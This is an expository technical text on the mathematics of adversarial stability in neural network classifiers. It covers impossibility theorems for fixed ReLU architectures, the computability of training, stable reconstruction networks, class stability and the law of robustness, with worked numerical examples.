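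A fixed architecture can still be too large to build, because the required size can grow exponentially with the dimension d. A grid with 16 positions along each coordinate holds 16^d points, all far enough apart, and a problem could give each point either label. An architecture that can solve all these problems needs at least 2^(16^d) different settings of its weights. If each weight has 32 bits, it needs at least 16^d/32 weights, which is 34 billion for ten coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the required number of weights has about 3,700 digits. These figures are for an architecture that can handle every possible labelling of the grid, and a particular problem may need far fewer weights.

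### How much data the theorem needs

The table shows the theorem's condition on r + s for particular networks, with the constant C at about four million, layers of 100 units, q = 1 and p = 0.05.

| Hidden layers | Product P | Draws required with C = 4 million | Draws required with separate constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
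| 10 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^36 | 1.1 × 10^34 |

For two layers, raising 10,201 to the power of 3/2 gives 1,030,301, and multiplying by C gives about four trillion draws. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and the usual ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million. No data set could ever satisfy the condition for ten layers of 100 units, which is still a small network by current standards.

Bastounis and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. Their proof needs a constant of four million only for the term p^(−3), which comes from a crude bound on the chance of drawing too few different points. For the term that contains the architecture, their stated conditions require only about 9,500. The last column of the table applies each constant to its own term, which lowers the requirement for two layers by a factor of more than 100.

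Networks can fail on this distribution with much smaller data sets. By a direct estimate from the probabilities, a million draws contain enough different points for the true label to change about 12,000 times along the line of shadows. A network with two layers of 100 units can change its label at most 10,201 times. Correcting one wrong label alters the number of changes by at most two, so the network must mislabel at least about 900 of the shadows. A data set smaller than ImageNet's is therefore enough to make every network of that size fail on this problem.

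The same estimate is much weaker for deep networks. For ten layers of 100 units, the count of pieces rules out success only after about 10^30 draws. Such a network has only about 91,000 weights, and nobody has shown that it could arrange 10^20 pieces to match these particular bands. It may well fail with far fewer draws, but the theorem does not prove that it does. The theorem therefore leaves the question of stability open for deep networks and data sets of realistic size.

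### Other activation functions

The proof uses only one property of the ReLU, which is that a unit receiving an affine function of x_1 has at most one breakpoint. Leaky ReLU, which returns 0.01·t instead of 0 when t is negative, has the same property. Bastounis and colleagues remark, without writing out a proof, that their techniques would give similar results for it and for versions with other slopes. The count also extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. If the function has k breakpoints, a layer of N units cuts each interval on which its inputs are affine in x_1 into at most kN + 1 smaller ones, and the rest of the argument holds with a larger P.

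It breaks down for an activation function with infinitely many pieces. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, constructed one that is continuous and easy to compute:

σ(t) = | t − 2⌊(t+1)/2⌋ | for t ≥ 0, and σ(t) = t/(1 + |t|) for t < 0.

For positive t the graph zigzags from 0 to 1 and back over every interval of length 2. For negative t it is a smooth curve that levels off towards −1. They proved that networks with 11 hidden layers of 36d(2d+1) units each can approximate any continuous function on a d-dimensional cube to within any error. The architecture depends only on d, so a smaller error requires different weights but no more units.

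For example, a single zigzag unit σ(n·x) takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on at the n + 1 evenly spaced points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, for any n. Fitting more points this way requires only a larger weight, whereas a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least n − 1 units to match the same labels.

No fixed ReLU architecture can do the same. Petersen and colleagues report that the functions a ReLU architecture with one hidden layer can compute form a closed set when the error is the largest gap between two functions. So for any continuous function outside the set, there is a positive error that no choice of weights can get below. They left open whether the set is closed for deeper ReLU networks, but the count of pieces still limits the accuracy of those networks, since a function that swings between 0 and 1 more than P times differs from the network's output by at least 1/2 at some point.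 With most other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid, the set is not closed. A sequence of networks can then approach a function that the architecture cannot compute exactly, but only with weights that grow without bound.

Shen and colleagues also proved an exact result for classification. If each of finitely many bounded closed sets that do not overlap is assigned a rational number, some network with the same width and 12 hidden layers outputs exactly the assigned number everywhere on each set.

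This result applies to the problem of Bastounis and colleagues. For any sample, let one set consist of narrow strips around the x_1 positions of the odd points, and the other of strips around the even points. The strips extend far enough in the other coordinates to include every allowed perturbation. By the theorem of Shen and colleagues, when d = 2, some network with 12 layers of 360 units gives the correct label throughout both sets. The architecture stays the same however large the sample is. Together, the two theorems imply that a fixed architecture can be accurate and stable on this problem with the right activation function, so the restriction to ReLU in the journal abstract is necessary.

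The network keeps its number of weights fixed by storing information in their digits, so the weights must be precise. In the one-unit example with n equal to a million, raising the weight by one part in a million changes the output at x = 1 from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the precision needed to store the parameters may grow exponentially with the dimension, which Shen and colleagues call the curse of memory. For ten coordinates, the construction adjusts about 1.3 million parameters and sets all the others to zero. To represent every labelling of the grid of 16^10 points, those parameters would need an average of about 860,000 bits each. Shen and colleagues do not know how often real problems would require such precision, and suggest a larger network as one way to reduce it.

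### Networks whose stability is easy to prove

A stable network is more useful if someone can check that it is stable. Interval analysis is a fast way to check. It passes a range of inputs through the network and calculates a range for each unit in turn. The final range always contains every possible output, but it may be much too wide, because the method treats the units as if they varied independently.

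The network with 12 units for the six points has this problem. It outputs exactly 0 whenever x_1 is within 0.01 of point 5, so it is stable there. Interval analysis cannot prove this because it gives an output range of about −1.7 to 1.7, ignoring that units with opposite signs rise and fall together.

However, an earlier theorem for real numbers shows that for any continuous function on a bounded closed region, there is a network for which interval analysis gives ranges as close as desired to the function's true ranges. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for computer arithmetic, in which every number has a limited number of digits and every operation rounds its result.

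In floating-point arithmetic the result becomes exact. If a classifier on floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 keeps its label within some radius of each point in a chosen set, then there is a neural network that gives the same labels on that set, and interval analysis can prove that the network is stable within the same radius. This holds for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, provided that the software rounds their values correctly.

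The proof begins with a network that acts as a switch, using rounding errors to map all inputs below a threshold to one number and all inputs above it to another. Combining switches gives a network that detects whether an input lies in a given box. Adding the detectors for all the boxes inside a set gives a detector for the set, and a weighted sum of such detectors reproduces any function. Rounding makes the proof work even when the activation function is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Over the real numbers, a network with that activation function is affine, so it can change its label only once along a line.

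Exactness is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, which also rules out the infinite sequence of bands on which the fixed-architecture theorem depends. For example, an image pixel stored in eight bits has 256 possible values, so the label can change at most 255 times along that coordinate. For a given number of coordinates, the depth of the network that Hwang and colleagues construct does not depend on the function. Since there are only finitely many functions on a finite set of inputs, one architecture can be wide enough to represent them all, and more data will never require a larger one.

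That architecture is far too large to build. The construction may need a separate detector for each interval between single-precision numbers, and the about 2.1 billion such numbers between −1 and 1 form more than 10^18 intervals even for a single coordinate. The result shows that provable stability does not in principle limit what a network can represent, but it does not explain how to achieve that stability at a practical size. Hwang and colleagues cite a wide gap in practice, with accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for the best provably robust ones.

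### The perfect unstable feature

The accurate networks in part (i) depend on x_2 matching the label at every data point. Suppose instead that x_2 matched the label in only 95% of draws, with the mismatches occurring at random. A network that used only x_2 would then be 95% accurate, while the network of 10,002 units from earlier in this section, which uses x_2 only beyond point 5,000, would be about 99.9% accurate. A designer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have a reason to prefer the larger network, which would also be more stable. When x_2 is a perfect feature, the single-unit network is already correct everywhere, so there is no accuracy to gain from choosing the larger one.

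Bastounis and colleagues take their theorem to show that standard deep learning, which fixes the architecture before training, cannot cure instability. They think instability may still be curable, but only by a different method, because the size of a stable and accurate network must depend on the amount and properties of the data.

For the problems they construct, that conclusion is correct if the goal is stability at every data point. It does not hold for classification in general, because a fixed architecture is enough wherever the clearance stays above the required radius, though that architecture may be impractically large. A variable architecture would not be enough either, since someone would still have to find the right weights. They leave open whether the larger stable networks approximately solve a training problem that accounts for perturbations, and whether any efficient algorithm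 could compute these networks.

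## Whether training can find a stable network that exists

A large enough architecture can contain a stable network, but training still has to find its weights. According to a second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (3.5 in the journal, 3.4 in the preprint), some training problems have solutions that no algorithm can reliably compute.

### What the algorithm has to compute

Training seldom reaches the lowest possible loss, so the theorem covers approximate minimisers. For a tolerance ε above zero, these are networks whose loss is at most ε higher than that of any other network with the same architecture. One always exists, because a loss cannot fall below zero.

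The theorem also requires that a loss of at most ε puts every output within some distance ε̂ < 1/2 of its label. For example, with the mean squared error on 12 points, ε = 0.0008 gives an ε̂ of about 0.1, since a single point could account for the whole loss.

The algorithm only has to return the outputs of some approximate minimiser at the training points, not its weights. This makes the theorem stronger than a related result in *Computability of Optimizers* (2023), which proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss of a certain shallow network. That result concerns the weights, and an algorithm might fail to find the right weights but still come close to the right function.

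A further assumption is that the algorithm cannot read the training points exactly. It can read each coordinate to within 2^(−k), for any k, and then read it again with a larger k, but only finitely many times. It must also succeed whichever numbers within that distance it receives. Bastounis and colleagues justify this by noting that a computer stores 1/3 as a rounded binary fraction, and that rounding errors during a calculation often have the same effect as a small change to the input.

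Second, the algorithm may use random numbers, as ordinary training does when it picks examples in random order. The theorem therefore concerns the algorithm's probability of success.

The classification function is f_a, the function with infinitely many bands from the first theorem, and P is again the product (N_1 + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1). For any ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer, any number of training points r ≥ 3P, any randomised algorithm and any p below 1/2, there are uncountably many training sets of r points on which the algorithm fails with probability greater than p. The algorithm fails if its answer differs from the outputs of every approximate minimiser by at least 1/4 − 3ε̂/4 at one or more points. With ε̂ = 0.1, this distance is 0.175.

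### Two training sets that look the same

The proof uses the first r points of the earlier construction, but δ, the second coordinate of the even-numbered points, can now be zero. For example, with three hidden units, P is 4 and r is 12.

For any δ > 0, the network ρ(x_2/δ) fits all 12 labels exactly. The lowest loss is therefore zero, and every approximate minimiser has outputs within ε̂ of the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

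If δ = 0, the 12 points lie on a line with alternating labels. A network with four linear pieces cannot fit these labels, so every such network has at least one output that is 1/2 or more away from its label. The right answers for δ = 0 therefore differ from the right answers for δ > 0 by at least 1/2 − ε̂ (0.4 in the example) at some point. Six points would be enough to guarantee an error of at least 1/2, so the condition r ≥ 3P is stricter than necessary.

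Suppose that δ is zero, and that the algorithm receives 0 each time it requests a second coordinate. It stops after reading the coordinates to within 2^(−30), or about 10^(−9). If δ had been 10^(−10), the same zeros would have been allowed replies, and the algorithm would have returned the same outputs. In at least one of the two cases, these outputs must therefore be wrong by at least 1/4 − ε̂/2, which is half the gap between the right answers.

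Randomising the algorithm does not remove this problem. A randomised algorithm might return an answer that suits δ = 0 on some runs and one that suits δ > 0 on others. No answer suits both, so at least one kind comes up in at most half of the runs. Some runs may read many more digits than others, so the proof uses a positive δ small enough that nearly all runs read too few digits to distinguish it from 0. The probability of failure can therefore be brought as close to 1/2 as desired.

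The proof covers every rule whose answer depends on finitely many digits of the data, including rules that no computer could carry out. It therefore does not depend on training getting stuck in a local minimum, which is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Even a device that instantly supplied an approximate minimiser for any rounded training set would not help, because the rounded data are the same in both cases.

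The assumption of inexact inputs, by contrast, is essential, because an algorithm that could read the second coordinate of point 2 exactly would only have to check whether it is zero.

### What the theorem does not cover

Counting linear pieces shows that the accurate network the algorithm fails to find is itself unstable, so the theorem does not rule out computing the larger, stable network. Someone who knows that the labels depend only on x_1 can build such a network from trapezoids for the training points alone, after reading their positions precisely enough to tell apart points with different labels.

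This result is also weaker than the first theorem because the training set depends on the algorithm. In the first theorem, every network of a given size fails on the same problem, but here no single training set makes every algorithm fail. For example, an algorithm that returns the labels is right for every positive δ and wrong only when δ is zero.

Finally, the proof relies on weights that can grow without limit. With δ = 10^(−10), the network ρ(x_2/δ) has a weight of ten billion. If the weights are capped, all networks of the architecture have Lipschitz constants below a common bound. If the data are then read precisely enough, the remaining error changes every output by a negligible amount. For a continuous loss, a slow search over a fine grid of weights would find an approximate minimiser among the capped networks.

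The problem disappears for data with a fixed number of digits, such as images with eight bits per pixel value, because an algorithm can read the stored values exactly. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) prove that no learning algorithm can recover every neural network exactly from examples when the data are real-valued, though accepting an approximation can avoid this limit. They also show that in quantised versions of the task, where all values come from a discrete set, the limit does not arise or can be partly overcome.

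Boche and colleagues also show that a classifier on the real numbers is computable only if a program can confirm each class after reading finitely many digits. A threshold at 1/2 fails this test because, when the input is exactly 1/2, no finite number of digits can rule out a slightly smaller value. Quantisation moves this difficulty to an earlier step, because no algorithm can always determine which quantised value faithfully represents a given real number.

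The theorem concerns constructed data on which the best achievable loss depends on differences too small for the algorithm to have read. It gives no reason to think that ordinary image collections are like this.

### Reconstructing images to a limited number of digits

A similar barrier exists outside classification. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied inverse problems, in which a network has to recover an unknown x from measurements

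y = Ax + e.

The matrix A describes the measuring device, and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), x is the image and y is a selection of its frequencies. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so the measurements are consistent with many images. A common remedy is to choose a sparse solution, one with few nonzero coefficients, by minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

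A case with two unknowns shows how an algorithm can fail at this. The task is to minimise |x_1| + |x_2| subject to a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 = 1, where a_1 and a_2 are both very close to 1. If a_1 is slightly larger, the solution is close to (1, 0), and if a_2 is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). An algorithm that has not read enough digits to tell which is larger must miss one of these solutions by at least about 0.7. If the measurement on the right-hand side of the constraint is 0.001 instead of 1, the unavoidable error shrinks to about 0.0007, so the algorithm can easily get the first few decimal places right but not the later ones.

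The theorem, which also appears in the preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, makes such thresholds precise. For any whole number K above 2 and any positive whole number L, there is a class of inverse problems with the following properties:

- For every problem in the class there is a neural network that solves it, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with probability greater than 1/2.
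- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 2 digits from at most L training data.

These problems are well-conditioned by the standard measures, so they lack the usual signs of numerical difficulty. As in the theorem on classification, the inputs are inexact, and the result holds even for machines that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

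Colbrook and colleagues tested two kinds of network on three classes of problems, using approximate data. The two networks' errors were about 0.30 and 0.26 on the first class, 0.003 and 0.0026 on the second, and 0.000003 and 0.0000015 on the third. In each class, both networks reached the threshold accuracy but did not improve on it.

The same work contains a positive result. Instability in an inverse problem arises when two visibly different images produce almost the same measurements, because a network that recovers both accurately must change its output greatly after a tiny change in its input. To exclude this, Colbrook and colleagues require the matrix A to have a robust null space property, which roughly means that A cannot map two different sparse images to almost the same measurements.

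Under this condition, an algorithm can compute stable networks called FIRENETs (Fast Iterative REstarted NETworks). Each layer performs part of a step of an iterative optimisation method, so the algorithm builds the network from the matrix and a few known constants instead of searching for weights with low loss. The reconstruction error has three parts. One shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, another is proportional to the noise in the measurements, and the third depends on how far the image is from sparse.

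The assumptions are realistic for some imaging tasks. If the frequencies are chosen at random in a suitable way, the matrix satisfies a version of the condition with high probability for images that are sparse in a wavelet basis, a standard way of coding images by detail at different scales. The FIRENET remained stable when Colbrook and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations. A U-net, a common type of reconstruction network, was fairly stable after training on images of ellipses, but when they added a detail unlike anything in its training set, the U-net almost entirely removed it.

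FIRENETs reconstruct images, so they do not settle the question for classifiers, but they show that an algorithm can compute a stable network when the problem has enough known structure. The impossibility result, by contrast, concerns specially constructed classes of problems.

### A stable and an unstable network of the same size

In the first theorem, the chosen architecture contains no network that is both accurate and stable. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem where the architecture contains both a stable and an unstable network, each with zero loss.

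The data have n coordinates and lie on the sphere of radius 1. Points with label 1 have half of the probability, spread evenly over the 2^n corners of a cube that just fits inside the sphere, where every coordinate is 1/√n or −1/√n. Points with label 0 have the other half and lie on parts of the sphere outside a larger cube, whose faces are 1 + ε times as far from the centre. Points with different labels are therefore at least ε/√n apart.

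In two dimensions, the points with label 1 are the four corners (±0.707, ±0.707). Let the points with label 0 be (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which is possible with ε = 0.4. Now consider a network with four hidden units and the score

s(x) = −ρ(x_1 − t) − ρ(−x_1 − t) − ρ(x_2 − t) − ρ(−x_2 − t).

It returns label 1 if the score is at least 0, which happens exactly when both coordinates lie between −t and t. Two values of t give the two networks:

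| | t = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | t = 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.849 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from a point with label 1 to the boundary | 0 | 0.141 |
| Distance from a point with label 0 to the boundary | 0.293 | 0.151 |

The first network's decision boundary passes exactly through the points with label 1, so pushing any coordinate of such a point outwards, however slightly, changes the label. The second network's boundary leaves space between itself and the points on both sides.

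In n dimensions, both networks need 2n units in the first hidden layer, and extra units or layers do no harm. The second network is accurate and stable on every point the distribution can produce, so a fixed architecture is enough for any amount of data. If training returns the first network, the cause is the loss or the algorithm, and adding units would not fix the problem.

With high probability, the first network is unstable on almost half of the data or more. If there are M training and validation points in total, then for any q between 0 and 1/2, the network is unstable on at least (1/2 − q)·M of them, rounded down, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). For 1,000 points and q = 0.05, this means at least 450 unstable points with a probability of more than 99%.

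### Loss, small weights and margins

The two networks have the same weight matrices and differ only in their biases, which depend on t. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues stress that this difference can be arbitrarily small. They multiply everything inside the hidden units by a constant κ, which leaves all the labels unchanged because only the sign of the score matters. In the two-dimensional example, the difference is then 0.141κ.

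This is less striking than it sounds, because a small κ shrinks all of these weights along with the difference between them. The numbers that depend on t still differ by 20% relative to their size.

The rescaling shows why weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights, cannot be relied on here. Both networks can have weights as small as desired, so the penalty can be close to zero for either. At equal κ, a penalty that includes the added numbers is lower for the unstable network, because its t is smaller. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the score does not help on its own either, because a smaller κ makes the score as smooth as desired without moving the boundary.

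However, the theorem computes the loss from the labels produced by thresholding the scores, while ordinary training computes it from the scores themselves. With the common cross-entropy loss, which converts the score into a probability, a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/2 and gives a loss of about 0.69 at each point with label 1. Raising the scores at the corners above zero would therefore lower the training loss there, and the same architecture can do this by adding a constant in its last layer.

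That alone does not guarantee a useful radius. If we set t to 1/√2, add 0.001 to the score and multiply the result by a million, the corners have a score of 1,000 and the cross-entropy is practically zero on all the data. But moving one coordinate outwards by slightly more than 0.001 still changes the label.

A better criterion is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, as in the training method of Tsuzuku and colleagues. With t = 1/√2 and 0.146 added to the score, every data point has a margin of about 0.146. The Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is √2, so the guaranteed radius is about 0.10. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues argue that requiring a margin between the classes does not solve the problem. They are right about a gap between the scores of the two classes, because the threshold can still lie at the edge of the gap, but a margin that the loss measures from the threshold on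 both sides does solve it.

They acknowledge that adversarial training could also help, but warn that checking every point in a ball around each example takes a lot of computation when n is large.

### What random noise can detect

Another test, which needs less computation, adds random noise to the examples and checks whether the labels change. It works well on the unstable network above. At a corner, a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged only if it moves all n coordinates inwards, which has a probability of 1/2^n. With ten coordinates, a single noisy copy of a point with label 1 reveals the instability 99.9% of the time. With 20 coordinates, one random perturbation changes the labels of 450 such points at once with a probability of at least 99.95%.

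Noise is so effective here because 2n flat pieces of the boundary surround the point and n of them meet at the corner. It is much less effective near a single flat boundary. Suppose an image with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, lies at a distance m from such a boundary. An attacker who knows the direction straight toward the boundary needs a perturbation only slightly longer than m. A random perturbation points almost entirely parallel to the boundary, and its component toward or away from the boundary is typically 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length. Even if it is ten times as long as m, it crosses the boundary only about once in 70 million attempts. To cross once in six attempts, it has to be about 55 times as long as m.

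A classifier can pass thousands of tests with large random noise and still fail under a much smaller perturbation chosen to change its output. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues examine such classifiers in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023).

Checking a sample can also miss unstable points, even when each check is a valid certificate. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues move k of the 2^n corners outwards until they lie exactly on the boundary of the stable network. The network is then unstable at those k points and stable at all the others. A random draw hits one of the k unstable points with probability k/2^(n+1). For n = 30 and k = 1, there is about a 99.95% chance that a million draws would all miss the unstable point and receive certificates.

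They conclude that excluding such points would take a data set exponentially large in n. But the points are also exponentially rare. If a million independent draws all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million future draws will fail. This may be good enough for inputs that arise by chance, but not if an attacker can choose the input.

All of these examples use constructed data. On ordinary data, a trained network's boundary is unlikely to run exactly through half of the data points. A weaker conclusion still applies there, which is that a low loss and small weights do not show how far the boundary is from the data points.

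### Stability as an average distance

In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) measure that distance directly. They object to the Lipschitz constant because a classification function jumps from one label to another, which makes its constant infinite however far apart the jumps are. The constant also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the label values. It becomes a thousand times as large if the labels are 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1.

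Their alternative begins with the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different label:

h(x) = inf { ‖x − z‖ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }.

The class stability of f is the integral of h over the input domain. On the interval from −1 to 1, counting only label changes inside the interval, a function that changes its label once, at 0, has a class stability of 1. If the change is at −1/2, this rises to 5/4, because more of the interval is far from the boundary. A function that gives opposite labels to rational and irrational numbers has a class stability of zero. A second version ignores exceptions that take up no volume, such as a single mislabelled point.

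Liu and Hansen prove that for every measurable classification function on a closed and bounded domain, there is a network with one hidden layer whose class stability, in this second version, is close to the function's or higher. The network is wrong only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and it correctly classifies any finite list of chosen points that lie away from the decision boundary.

This is consistent with the fixed-architecture theorem for two reasons. First, the required width depends on the function, the chosen points and the desired precision, so the architecture is not fixed. Second, class stability averages over the volume of the input space, whereas robust accuracy counts examples. For example, the banded function f_a with a = 1 and two coordinates has a class stability of about 0.135, and the widest band contributes 93% of that. The bands from number 7 onwards contribute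 less than 0.2%, although they contain 41% of the probability in the distribution of the first theorem. A network can therefore have nearly ideal class stability and still fail on a large share of the data.

The definition also doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so the theorem needs a separate condition on the volume of errors. The distance h at each actual example is more informative to a designer than its integral over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise.

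In the proof of a companion theorem, Liu and Hansen construct a target for the network that gives the correct label a score equal to the distance h and every other label a score of zero. This target has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is stable in the older sense too. But they point out that the usual losses compare the network's scores with the labels, so training does not usually lead to this target. On unbounded domains, a stable network may have to change size with the input, and they call it a major open problem whether an algorithm can choose the right network for each input.

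## How many parameters smooth fitting needs

A classifier with a large margin and a small Lipschitz constant is stable, and those two numbers are enough to prove it. According to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, 2021), fitting the training data this smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it, where d is the number of input coordinates.

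### The law of robustness

The law concerns noisy labels. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label at each input, averaged over the inputs. For example, if labels are −1 or 1 and mistakes flip 10% of them at random, an input whose true label is 1 has an average label of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. No function can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. A function can get below σ² on the training data only by matching some of the accidental flips.

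Let p be the number of adjustable parameters in a family of functions, such as all the networks with one architecture. Draw n labelled examples at random. With high probability, every function f in the family that fits them below the noise level,

(1/n) · Σ ( f(x_i) − y_i )² ≤ σ² − γ for some γ > 0,

has a Lipschitz constant K in the ℓ2 norm of at least about

(γ/σ) · √(nd/p).

"About" hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all functions in the family at once, so no training method can avoid it.

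For example, suppose the data are 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Then σ² = 1, and a perfect fit has γ = 1. With 10,000 parameters, K must be around 10 or more, so the guaranteed radius, which is 1/K for a perfect fit with a margin of 1, is at most about 0.1. With a million parameters, the bound on K falls to around 1. No perfect fit can have a K much lower than that, because the points lie about 1.4 apart and the function has to change by 2 between opposite labels.

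The bound is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump around each training point, with height equal to the point's label y_i, and add up the bumps. In high dimensions the points are far enough apart for the sum to fit every label with a K of order 1. Describing this function takes n(d + 1) parameters, for the n points and their labels. To use fewer, they first project the points onto p/n dimensions. This brings the points closer together and raises K to about √(nd/p), in line with the law.

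Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured the law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) for networks with one hidden layer of k units, where it is K ≥ c·√(n/k) for some constant c. Smooth fitting would then take about one unit per data point, while fitting alone takes about one unit per d data points. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, smooth fitting would take about 60,000 units, while fitting alone takes about 77.

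### Why a small family cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. A distribution has this property if, for some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant K satisfies

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −dt²/(2cK²) ),

where E f is the average of f over the distribution. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the function f(x) = x_1 ranges from −1 to 1, but at a random point it is typically only about 0.01 away from 0. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have the property, as do suitably scaled normal distributions. The law also allows mixtures of such distributions.

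Suppose the labels are coin flips and the function f is fixed before the data is seen. To fit the labels, f must equal 1 at about half of the n points and −1 at the rest. Isoperimetry implies that f cannot take both values often, so at least one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/K²). Since about half of the points need that value, the probability that f fits all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/K²), up to constants in the exponent.

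In a family of N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times the bound for a single function, or N·exp(−nd/K²). This is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/K². A family with p real parameters contains infinitely many functions, but nearly equal parameters give nearly equal functions, so counting the settings on a fine grid is enough. Then ln N is about p times a logarithmic factor. Substituting this into the condition on ln N and solving for K gives the law.

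For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and K = 1, nd/K² is 100,000. A model that stores each parameter in 32 bits has at most 2^(32p) settings, so ln N is at most about 22p, and the model needs at least about 4,500 parameters, again leaving aside constants. At this size, the logarithmic factor lowers the bound considerably, from nd to about nd/22.

The grid is finite only if the weights are bounded. The bound can grow as any fixed power of n and d, because the result depends on it only through its logarithm. Some bound is necessary because a single unlimited parameter can act as an index into a list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one such parameter and a specially designed activation function. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^(3/2), yet with high probability some value of the parameter lets it match at least three quarters of the random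 labels on up to 2^d/100 points. The parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d), so it can hold a very large amount of information, much like the weights in the construction by Shen and colleagues.

### Parameter counts for MNIST and ImageNet

Applying the law to real images requires choosing a value for d. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values do not look like digits. The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the actual images vary. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with the effective dimension in place of d, and they prove this for data spread over certain curved surfaces.

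Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of the data's dimension, d, of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. But data confined to a small region behave as if their dimension were higher, and Bubeck and Sellke use larger values in their own calculations. The table shows how much the required number of parameters, nd, depends on the value chosen for d.

| Images | n | Dimension | nd |
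|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 (Bubeck and Sellke) | 10^6 to 10^7 |
| ImageNet, full collection | 1.4 × 10^7 | about 700 to 7,000 (Bubeck and Sellke) | 10^10 to 10^11 |
| ImageNet, full collection | 1.4 × 10^7 | 40 | 5.6 × 10^8 |
| ImageNet, usual training set | 1.3 × 10^6 | 40 | 5.2 × 10^7 |

For MNIST, the range of one to ten million parameters overlaps with the range of about 200,000 to 3 million at which Mądry and colleagues obtained high robust accuracy. The older rule of one parameter per example would predict only 60,000.

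Bubeck and Sellke compare their figure of 10^10 to 10^11 parameters for ImageNet with the 10^8 to 10^9 parameters of the robustly trained networks of 2021. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet simply because the networks are too small. Their figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension. With a dimension of 40 and the usual training set, 52 million parameters would be enough, which is fewer than the networks of 2021 had. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) reports that models with 10^7 to 10^8 parameters can robustly fit ImageNet, and that one with 10^6 can robustly fit CIFAR-10.

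The figure nd also leaves out the factor γ/σ. Because γ is at most σ², the law requires only about σ²·nd parameters for a K of order 1. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the few per cent of images that good models get wrong as noise. If σ² is 0.02, the requirement falls from 0.9–9 million parameters to 18,000–180,000, possibly less than one per image.

The theorem also does not apply to data sets of this size. One of its conditions is nγ² ≥ 10,000·k·ln(8k/δ), where k is the number of distributions in the mixture and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With k = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, this requires at least about 127 million examples. The figures for MNIST and ImageNet therefore extrapolate a formula beyond what the theorem proves. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images in the ℓ∞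 norm rather than training error and smoothness in the ℓ2 norm.

### Models that do not fit the noise

The law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level. Without noise, the family might contain a small, smooth function that fits every label, so no lower bound on the number of parameters could hold. For example, if the label is 1 when x_1 is above 0.6 and −1 when it is below 0.4, with no data in between, a function with a slope of 10 and a few parameters fits any number of examples.

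Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited data sets are wrong, but a stable classifier does not have to reproduce these errors. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level, in which case the law's conclusion would not follow. They cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in support of stopping early.

The law still applies when a large network is trained and then compressed. If only s of the p weights in the final network are nonzero, the bound depends on s and only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

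### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption of isoperimetry and allow any distribution of inputs within distance 1 of the origin, in any norm. They still require bounded weights. The lower bound on K becomes, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

γ·√(n/p).

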